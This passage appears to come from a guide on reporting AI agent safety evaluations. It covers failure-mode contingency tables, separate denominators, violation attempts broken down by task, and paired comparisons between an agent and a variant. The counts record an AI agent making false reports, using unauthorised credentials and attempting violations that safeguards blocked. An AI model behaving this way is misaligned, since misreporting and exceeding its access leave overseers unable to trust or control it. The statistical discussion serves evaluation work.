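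| | False report | No false report |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised credentials | 1 | 2 |
| No unauthorised credentials | 1 | 496 |

A reader can calculate the rate of each failure mode and the overall failure rate from these four numbers. With twenty modes, a full table would have over a million cells, but the company only needs to list the combinations that occurred.

Each count needs its own denominator. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) keeps separate denominators for web pages, possible problems found on them, and recurring patterns, because one page can have several problems. The researchers also tested a model on 300 pages chosen to include a larger share of risky ones, and they warn against applying the resulting rates to the other pages.

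Separate totals may still not be enough for a reader with a new question. The web customer might want to know how often the agent attempts a violation, whether or not a safeguard blocks it. The observed frequency for that customer is 8.1% if all six blocked attempts happened in web runs, but 2.9% if they all happened in coding runs. The company can settle this by publishing a table of attempts by task.

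When two systems attempt the same tasks, the company should also publish the paired results, as *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* recommends for comparisons before and after an update. The agent failed four tasks that the variant passed, and the variant failed none that the agent passed. If the two were equally reliable, four such differences would all favour the same system one time in eight, so the evidence that the variant is safer is fairly weak, even though the two systems' ranges under Walley's model do not overlap. If there had been six differences, all in the variant's favour, the chance of such a one-sided result would be about 3%.
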